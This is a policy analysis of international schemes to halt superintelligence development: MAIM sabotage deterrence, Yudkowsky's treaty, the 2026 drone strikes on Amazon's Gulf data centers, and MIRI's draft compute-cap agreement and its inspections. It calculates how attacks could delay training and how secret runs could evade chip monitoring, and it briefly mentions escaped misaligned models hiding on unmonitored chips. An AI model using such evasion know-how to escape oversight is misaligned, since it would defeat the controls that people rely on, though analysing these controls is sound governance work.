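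IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the proposal's prediction from its recommendation. The proposal predicts that China would sabotage an American attempt to build superintelligence alone, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. It recommends that both countries raise their AI capabilities slowly and together, under a continuing threat of sabotage. Someone could accept that states will be tempted to sabotage each other and still think it unwise to base a policy on this.

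### Yudkowsky's treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had already argued that states should be willing to bomb data centers, but his purpose was to enforce a worldwide ban on large training runs. His TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an indefinite ban, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down all large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He later said he had not meant that they should use nuclear weapons first.

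In Yudkowsky's plan, an airstrike would enforce a rule that also bound the countries carrying it out, whereas under MAIM each state keeps developing AI and decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. Violations of Yudkowsky's rule would also be easier to detect, because a large cluster is hard to hide, while an intelligence recursion happens in software inside a data center. But his plan requires far more of the states that join, since they would first have to close their own large clusters.

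MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that Yudkowsky's plan assumes outsiders can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time to prevent smarter AI. The plan also needs a justification for attacking countries that never signed. One commenter on a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* knew of no treaty that allows force against a non-member that has not attacked first. In another discussion of the article, a commenter cited Israel's airstrikes on nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The strikes are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if somebody bombed a data center in China or the United States.

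### Drone strikes in the Gulf

Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centers in March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed structural damage, power failures and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, saying Amazon supported the US military.

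Amazon groups its data centers into physically separate availability zones so that one zone can take over if another fails. *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026) reports that the attack seriously impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and disrupted some services in the third. More than 109 Amazon services failed or slowed down, according to The Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building In Bahrain*. The outage affected three large UAE banks, two payment companies and the ride-sharing company Careem. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain sites again later that month.

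Amazon warned at the start that recovery would be slow. On 15 September, more than six months after the attack, it said it could not restore some of the sites. It could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones, and the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon said it was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for restoring service.

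The customers recovered much faster than the buildings. Amazon said most had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. The company had plenty of capacity elsewhere, with 39 regions worldwide. Its cloud revenue reached a record annual rate of $169 billion in the second quarter, so losing the Gulf sites did little visible harm to the company.

These strikes are good evidence that a few drones can put a data center out of use for months. They are weaker evidence about AI training, because the reports describe ordinary cloud services. A bank can move its website to a few servers in another country, while a large training run needs thousands of connected chips at once. Iran also attacked during an ongoing war, so the case shows little about how a country would respond to a strike on its leading AI project in peacetime.

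### What destroying one site would achieve

Suppose an attacker destroys a site with 300,000 H100-equivalents. This is 1.5% of the roughly 20 million in the world in May 2026. The number of H100s needed for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, working at 40% of their peak speed, is:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 145,000

The five leading American developers each used an average of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A developer of that size would still have 900,000 after the attack, six times as many as it needed for the run. But it would have to take them from other work, and they might not all be in one place.

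The delay depends on whether the developer has saved a copy of the partly trained model elsewhere and on how many replacement chips it can find. The delays in the table are for an attack on day 60 of the 100-day run and exclude the time needed to set up the new chips.

| Saved copy at another site | Chips available elsewhere | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 145,000 | None beyond set-up |
| Yes | 50,000 | 76 days |
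| No | 145,000 | 60 days |
| No | 50,000 | 250 days |

A developer that expected an attack would keep a recent copy elsewhere, because this costs very little compared with the run itself.

The chips are also replaceable. At the production rates Epoch AI expects for 2026, Nvidia would make 300,000 H100-equivalents in about five days and Huawei in about four months. The same attack would therefore hurt China much more than the United States if China had to rely on its own chips. A replacement data center would still need a building, power and a place in the queue for chips, so even an American developer might wait months for a new site.

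To delay a whole country, an attacker would have to destroy far more. If the Institute for Progress's rate of about 13 months for a sixteenfold difference in compute also holds for a sudden loss, setting American AI back by about a year would mean destroying fifteen-sixteenths of the country's computing power. The United States has about 15 million H100-equivalents, so this would take:

14 million ÷ 300,000 ≈ 47 sites

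This is a crude estimate, since repeated attacks would also kill staff, cut power and frighten investors. But one successful strike would probably delay a major program by weeks or months. An attacker who wanted a longer delay would do better to hit the chip factories. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the chip supply for months or years. Many of those factories are in Taiwan, however, so an attack on them could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

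An airstrike could achieve more under Yudkowsky's plan. If most countries had already closed their large clusters and were tracking chip sales, a rogue state might have only one big site and nowhere to buy replacement chips, so bombing that site could set it back by years.

### Knowing when to strike

A state that cannot see what its rival is doing may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is the main weakness of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Spies and satellites can count chips and data centers, but they may miss progress that comes from new algorithms rather than more hardware. DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush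 to build superintelligence.

Dispersal makes the problem worse, because at least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models, some at many sites, and developers can now spread one training run over several data centers. Espionage can add to the danger. Spies who watch a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and a state that discovers the spies may fear an attack is next.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race and would exist without their proposal. They argue that inspections and regular talks would reduce the dangers, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to agree to both. This is reasonable, but until such inspections exist, states would have to rely on spying. The recursion red line would be hard to enforce because a count of chips doesn't show what they are computing.

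The other difficulty is that states may have too little time to act. David Abecassis, a critic of the proposal, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. Nobody has observed a recursion, so a state would have to choose its red line without knowing which estimate is right. An earlier red line would allow more time but would also cover more ordinary research.

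Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that MAIM lacks the clear red lines of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja think some ambiguity is useful. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice a national power failure, while a rival's automated research could go on for weeks before anyone outside the company knew.

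### Would anyone believe the threat?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would change a rival's behavior. As Hendrycks and Khoja summarize the argument, a state loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

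Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state could threaten to attack only fully automated research, which would let its rival give up that research and continue with safer methods. Protecting a program against sabotage would also cost money and slow it down. This answers the objection for a state content to stay level, but a state that thinks it is about to win, or fears that its rival is, has much less reason to compromise.

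*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the three RAND researchers, went further and called the basic threat not credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out effectively without nuclear weapons. The replacement figures support this for physical attacks on data centers, but they are less relevant to covert sabotage, which might spoil a model without destroying any chips.

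The threat could also cause the war it is meant to prevent. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side fears the other is about to attack and so tries to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. They think escalation in small steps would make this less likely, because each step gives the other side a chance to stop. But a government that discovers tampering in one data center may not know whether its rival has just begun to escalate or is about to launch missiles.

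The MAIM proposal assumes that superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of hype about military AI's effect on deterrence. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI, could widen the gap quickly. Governments will act on what they believe, so even a mistaken belief that superintelligence would be decisive could lead to an attack.

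### Sites that can survive an attack

MAIM works best if data centers stay vulnerable, but owners have ordinary reasons to protect them. The UAE began considering underground data centers after the Iranian strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification by a state that also refused talks and inspections as evidence of hostile intent. A state that had just lost several data centers to drones might fortify the rest without any hostile intent, and its rivals could easily misread the fortification.

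RAND has since published nearly the opposite advice. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient. They draw on the Cold War, when each side helped steady the nuclear rivalry by protecting some of its weapons so that the other could not win by striking first. By analogy, a country whose AI program could survive the loss of several data centers would have less reason to panic in a crisis, and its rival would gain less by attacking.

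Spreading chips over many protected sites and keeping spare capacity would make a surprise attack less tempting without slowing AI development, which Frelinger and Mueller do not want to disrupt in the United States. But these measures would also make it harder for other governments to stop a dangerous project by force, including one that broke a treaty.

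## A worldwide cap on chips: MIRI's draft agreement

States could also stop dangerous projects by agreeing to limit everyone's training, including their own, and checking each other's chips. Yudkowsky sketched such an agreement in his TIME article, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt at a treaty text. In November 2025 Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI published a much fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. They worry most about misalignment, but they expect a halt to reduce misuse and the danger of war as well.

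The agreement would cap training, not the number of chips. But its governing council, which would at first include only the United States and China, could limit yearly chip production, mainly to stop members from stockpiling.

### The terms

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
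| Any other training | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Owning a group of connected chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents in speed or memory | Allowed only in a registered, monitored facility |

The limit on new models is a tenth of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 would have exceeded it by a factor of three, while Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, would have been allowed under monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how large a model must be to become dangerous, and because better methods make models of the same size more capable over time. By their count, 50 to 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025.

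Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The coalition's technical staff could ask for copies of the partly trained model, pause the run if it worried them, and make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

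Large data centers could stay where they are, and their owners would keep them. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving any registered chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

Chip factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but they would need the agreement of the whole council to sell chipmaking machines, because the effect of those sales lasts much longer. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor machines.

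The agreement's most unusual terms would have members restrict research on more efficient training methods, decentralized training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that bans on research are normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on hardware would fail without one. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in about four years, which sixteen unregistered H100s can do in about a week.

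If a member broke the rules, the council could demand extra monitoring, make it give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, including in non-member countries. They would have to publish their reasons and stop once the threat had ended. A member that wanted to leave would first have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

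### Five layers of checks

Inspectors would start with an inventory of existing chips, using sales records, electricity data, satellite images and interviews with the people who build data centers. They would look for the largest clusters first. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to complete a banned training run, and set deadlines for finding them.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Authorities find it by |
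|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

These times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, or 10^15 useful operations a second per H100. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, they would be two and a half times as long. The dates are well chosen, since for all but the largest clusters the authorities would arrive at about the time a banned run could finish. But the dates don't match the agreement, which gives members only 120 days to register every cluster above the limit.

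The second layer is monitoring at the factories. Inspectors would follow new chips from the making of the memory and processors through packaging and assembly to installation in a registered facility. This is the easiest layer because few companies do these steps, though Chinese chip factories would need inspectors too.

Third, members could ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Emptying a data center would take more than a day, but someone could drive 16 chips away in a van before inspectors arrived, although officials could search vehicles leaving the site. A more serious weakness is that the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. A refusal would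 look suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other, but neither could be sure of being allowed to inspect the other's sites.

Workload checks are the fourth layer. The owner of a registered data center would declare what its chips had been doing, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared jobs to check that the results matched. A small sample would be enough, because a banned training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, however many chips share the work. If inspectors repeated one chip-hour in every 10,000, they would pick about 28 from that run. This works only if a repeated job reliably exposes a false declaration, which is hard to guarantee because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic, or install slow cables that allow a model to run but make training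 impractical. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to turn the chips off.

The last layer relies on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. The agreement would void contracts that stop staff from reporting violations, and members would offer asylum to those who report them. Interviews and informants are the main way to enforce the research ban, because a chip inventory would not detect a few people testing a new idea on an ordinary computer.

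### The memory limit of 2026

The original draft measured clusters only by speed. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026), Rahman, also at MIRI, explained that this left a loophole. Someone could set up many sites, each just below 16 H100-equivalents, and train one model across all of them. The draft already forbade this, but if inspectors found one site, its owner could deny that it belonged to a network.

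The amended definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the limit that Rahman recommends. He calculates that this limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run, compared with an estimated 50% increase for a run of 10^25 FLOP. He also expects the network to be harder to keep secret because it would need more sites.

### How complete the inventory would have to be

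In May 2026 the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, so at most 2,000 sites could each hold 10,000 or more. The real number must be much lower, because the biggest companies' sites are far larger. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. If the United States and China each kept two resident inspectors at every large site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at commercial nuclear plants, they would need at most 8,000 inspectors between them.

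Small clusters are harder to find. If one chip in 20 were in a cluster of 16 to 100 chips, with an average of 32, inspectors would have to search universities, startups and offices for about 31,000 clusters.

They would also have to find nearly all of the chips. At Scher and colleagues' speed, the number needed to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year is:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 3,200 H100s

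The 3,200 H100s needed for such a run are 0.016% of the world's stock, so a 99.9% complete inventory would miss enough chips for six runs. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought about 200 times as many chips into China by the end of 2025 as one run needs. The chips would have to be in a few places to work well together, and they would draw over two megawatts in total. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips easily but are unsure about clusters of 1,000. The inventory would make a large secret run difficult and risky, but it could not rule one out.

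The task also grows with delay, because members could track chips from the factory once the agreement was in force but would have to search for all those sold before. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole stock in May.

### What the agreement would do about each danger

The agreement's main advantage over export controls in guarding against misaligned systems is that it would bind the leading American developers. They could not train larger models or make big changes to existing ones. If a model did escape, its copies could run undetected only on small servers or on chips the inventory had missed.

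But the agreement does much less to limit what finished models do. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not capable enough to advance AI research much by themselves. They warned that a halt begun after AI could automate that research would need controls on inference, which are more invasive. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, an agreement would have to include controls on inference from the start. Inspectors can tell training from inference by the traffic between chips, but they would have to see a model's work to find out whether it is designing its successor.

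The limit on further training also allows more than it seems to. Post-training DeepSeek-V3 took about 0.2% of its compute, or roughly 7 × 10^21 FLOP, which would not need approval. Larger efforts would still need approval, and later models have probably used more compute for post-training.

The agreement would help against misuse by preventing American and Chinese companies from publishing the next dangerous open model. It would do little about models that people can already download, and Scher and colleagues say it is not feasible to stop people from using them. The eight-chip servers that can run many of these models would stay below both the speed and memory limits. The biology model Evo 2 took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its developers would have needed an exception. A biology model trained with a hundredth of that compute would still need approval, but one trained with less than 10^22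 FLOP would not.

The agreement would remove the main incentive for states to race, since neither side could openly train a better model and each could count most of the other's chips. But a government might break the agreement openly. If it threw out the inspectors and took over a data center with 100,000 H100s, it could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. The ordinary dispute procedure gives a country five days just to explain itself. Scher and colleagues considered having members destroy the chips and close the factories, which might have lengthened the warning time to a decade or more. They decided against it because they think monitoring and the threat of force would be enough and existing AI is too useful to give up. Members therefore give up much less, but other governments would have only days or weeks to respond to a violation.

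### Three milder designs

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a temporary cut in computing power in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. If warning signs appeared, governments would reduce the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare. Industrial AI chips would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. One set of signatures would cover every chip, so no government could exempt its own. Buterin would use this only if legal liability were not enough. The cut would need no inspectors to judge which training runs are safe, but it would stop hospitals' chips along with AI laboratories'. It also depends on a component that existing chips don't have. A 99% cut in the May 2026 stock of chips would leave 200,000 H100-equivalents. A developer that controlled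 them all could do a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days, though the chips would probably be scattered.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, proposed permanent but much higher caps in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Developers could use up to 10^27 FLOP to train a model, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and could run it at up to 10^20 operations a second. GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a fifth of Aguirre's cap. The second cap limits inference, which MIRI's draft mostly leaves alone, but it is generous for small models. It equals the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, which on paper could run 27 million copies of a model like DeepSeek-V3, each writing 50 tokens a second. The caps would therefore stop the next big jump in training but would not remove capabilities that developers already have.

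The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 contains no cap. Its signers, who soon numbered more than 1,200, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that he had discussed the need to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Amodei published his own proposal in September. By November, lawyers were advising AI companies on the antitrust risks of safety pacts (Seul, Kully and Serafino, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, 2026). But President Trump opposes pacing the frontier and any binding AI rules,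 according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has the job of planning responses to AI threats, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, which is different from building tools to slow AI down.

An earlier MIRI draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, advises governments against smaller steps that only keep a later halt possible, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. But the two approaches would begin in much the same way. In the path to adoption in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China first track their own chips and start research on verification, and a government that wanted to meet the signers' request would probably do the same.

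### Power over the chips

The strongest objection is that whoever runs such a system would have great power over everyone else. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of it, such as tracking researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people could then control the most powerful technology. The agreement would also divide power by giving the United States and China a veto each.

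The vetoes would protect the two governments from each other, but not a Chinese or American researcher from their own government. They would not protect other countries, since the two could agree to deny chips to whoever they liked. The rest of the reply depends on superintelligence being fairly close. If it is, a few people may soon gain far more power than any chip inspector would have. If it is decades away or never comes, governments would have built the surveillance system to prevent something that was not about to happen.

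Scher and colleagues often cite nuclear controls as a precedent, but nuclear inspectors can monitor uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it produces. AI chips are general-purpose, so checking how they are used means learning something about their users' work. The draft agreement keeps this intrusion to a minimum as long as inspectors only have to tell training from inference. If inference were controlled too, they might have to read the questions people ask AI models.

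Allowing attacks on data centers adds another danger. Under the draft, members would promise not to retaliate if another member bombed a data center for a legitimate reason. A country outside the agreement would not have made that promise, and even a member might dispute the reason. Strict limits could also push a government toward a hidden military project with less outside oversight than today's companies have. Scher and colleagues respond that states would attack dangerous projects with or without an agreement, and that written conditions make mistakes less likely. This is plausible for a state that already fears superintelligence, but the agreement would also give a government with other motives a legal excuse for an attack.

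### Lost benefits and a sudden jump

A long halt would also deprive the world of the benefits of better AI. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, replies that people could keep using today's models, which could still transform science and medicine. Developers could also keep those models up to date. At 6 × 37 billion operations per token, an allowance of 10^23 FLOP is enough to train DeepSeek-V3 on about 450 billion more tokens, far more than it would need to catch up on a year's news. The same allowance could teach a model a lot about pathogens, so the inspectors approving the run would have to check the training data. The world would still lose whatever only larger or better-designed models could do, and nobody can estimate that loss well. Someone who thinks the halt prevents a 10% chance of extinction will accept a large loss that someone who thinks the chance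 is tiny would reject.

Another objection is that a cap stores up trouble. If companies keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods while training is limited, developers could make a sudden jump on the day the limit ends. Suppose that the stock of chips doubles every year and that efficiency triples. After five years, a developer with the same share of the chips could train with the equivalent of:

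2^5 × 3^5 = 32 × 243 ≈ 7,800 times as much compute

Without a cap, developers would have taken those gains in steps and might have noticed problems along the way. This is a serious problem for a cap on training alone, and it is the best argument for the two parts of MIRI's draft that seem most extreme, the research ban and the limit on chip production. If the research ban held, the factor of 243 would shrink toward 1, and the limit on chip production would do the same to the factor of 32. Neither would work perfectly, since secret or accidental progress would continue. Members could also raise the training limit gradually, testing the models trained at each level before going further, but they would have no chance to do this if the agreement collapsed.

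Buterin's cut is more exposed to a jump because factories could keep making chips during the cut, and all the chips would start running when the signatures resumed. But the cut would last only one or two years, so far fewer gains would accumulate. At the same rates, and with research continuing at full speed, the gains would reach a factor of 6 after one year and 36 after two.
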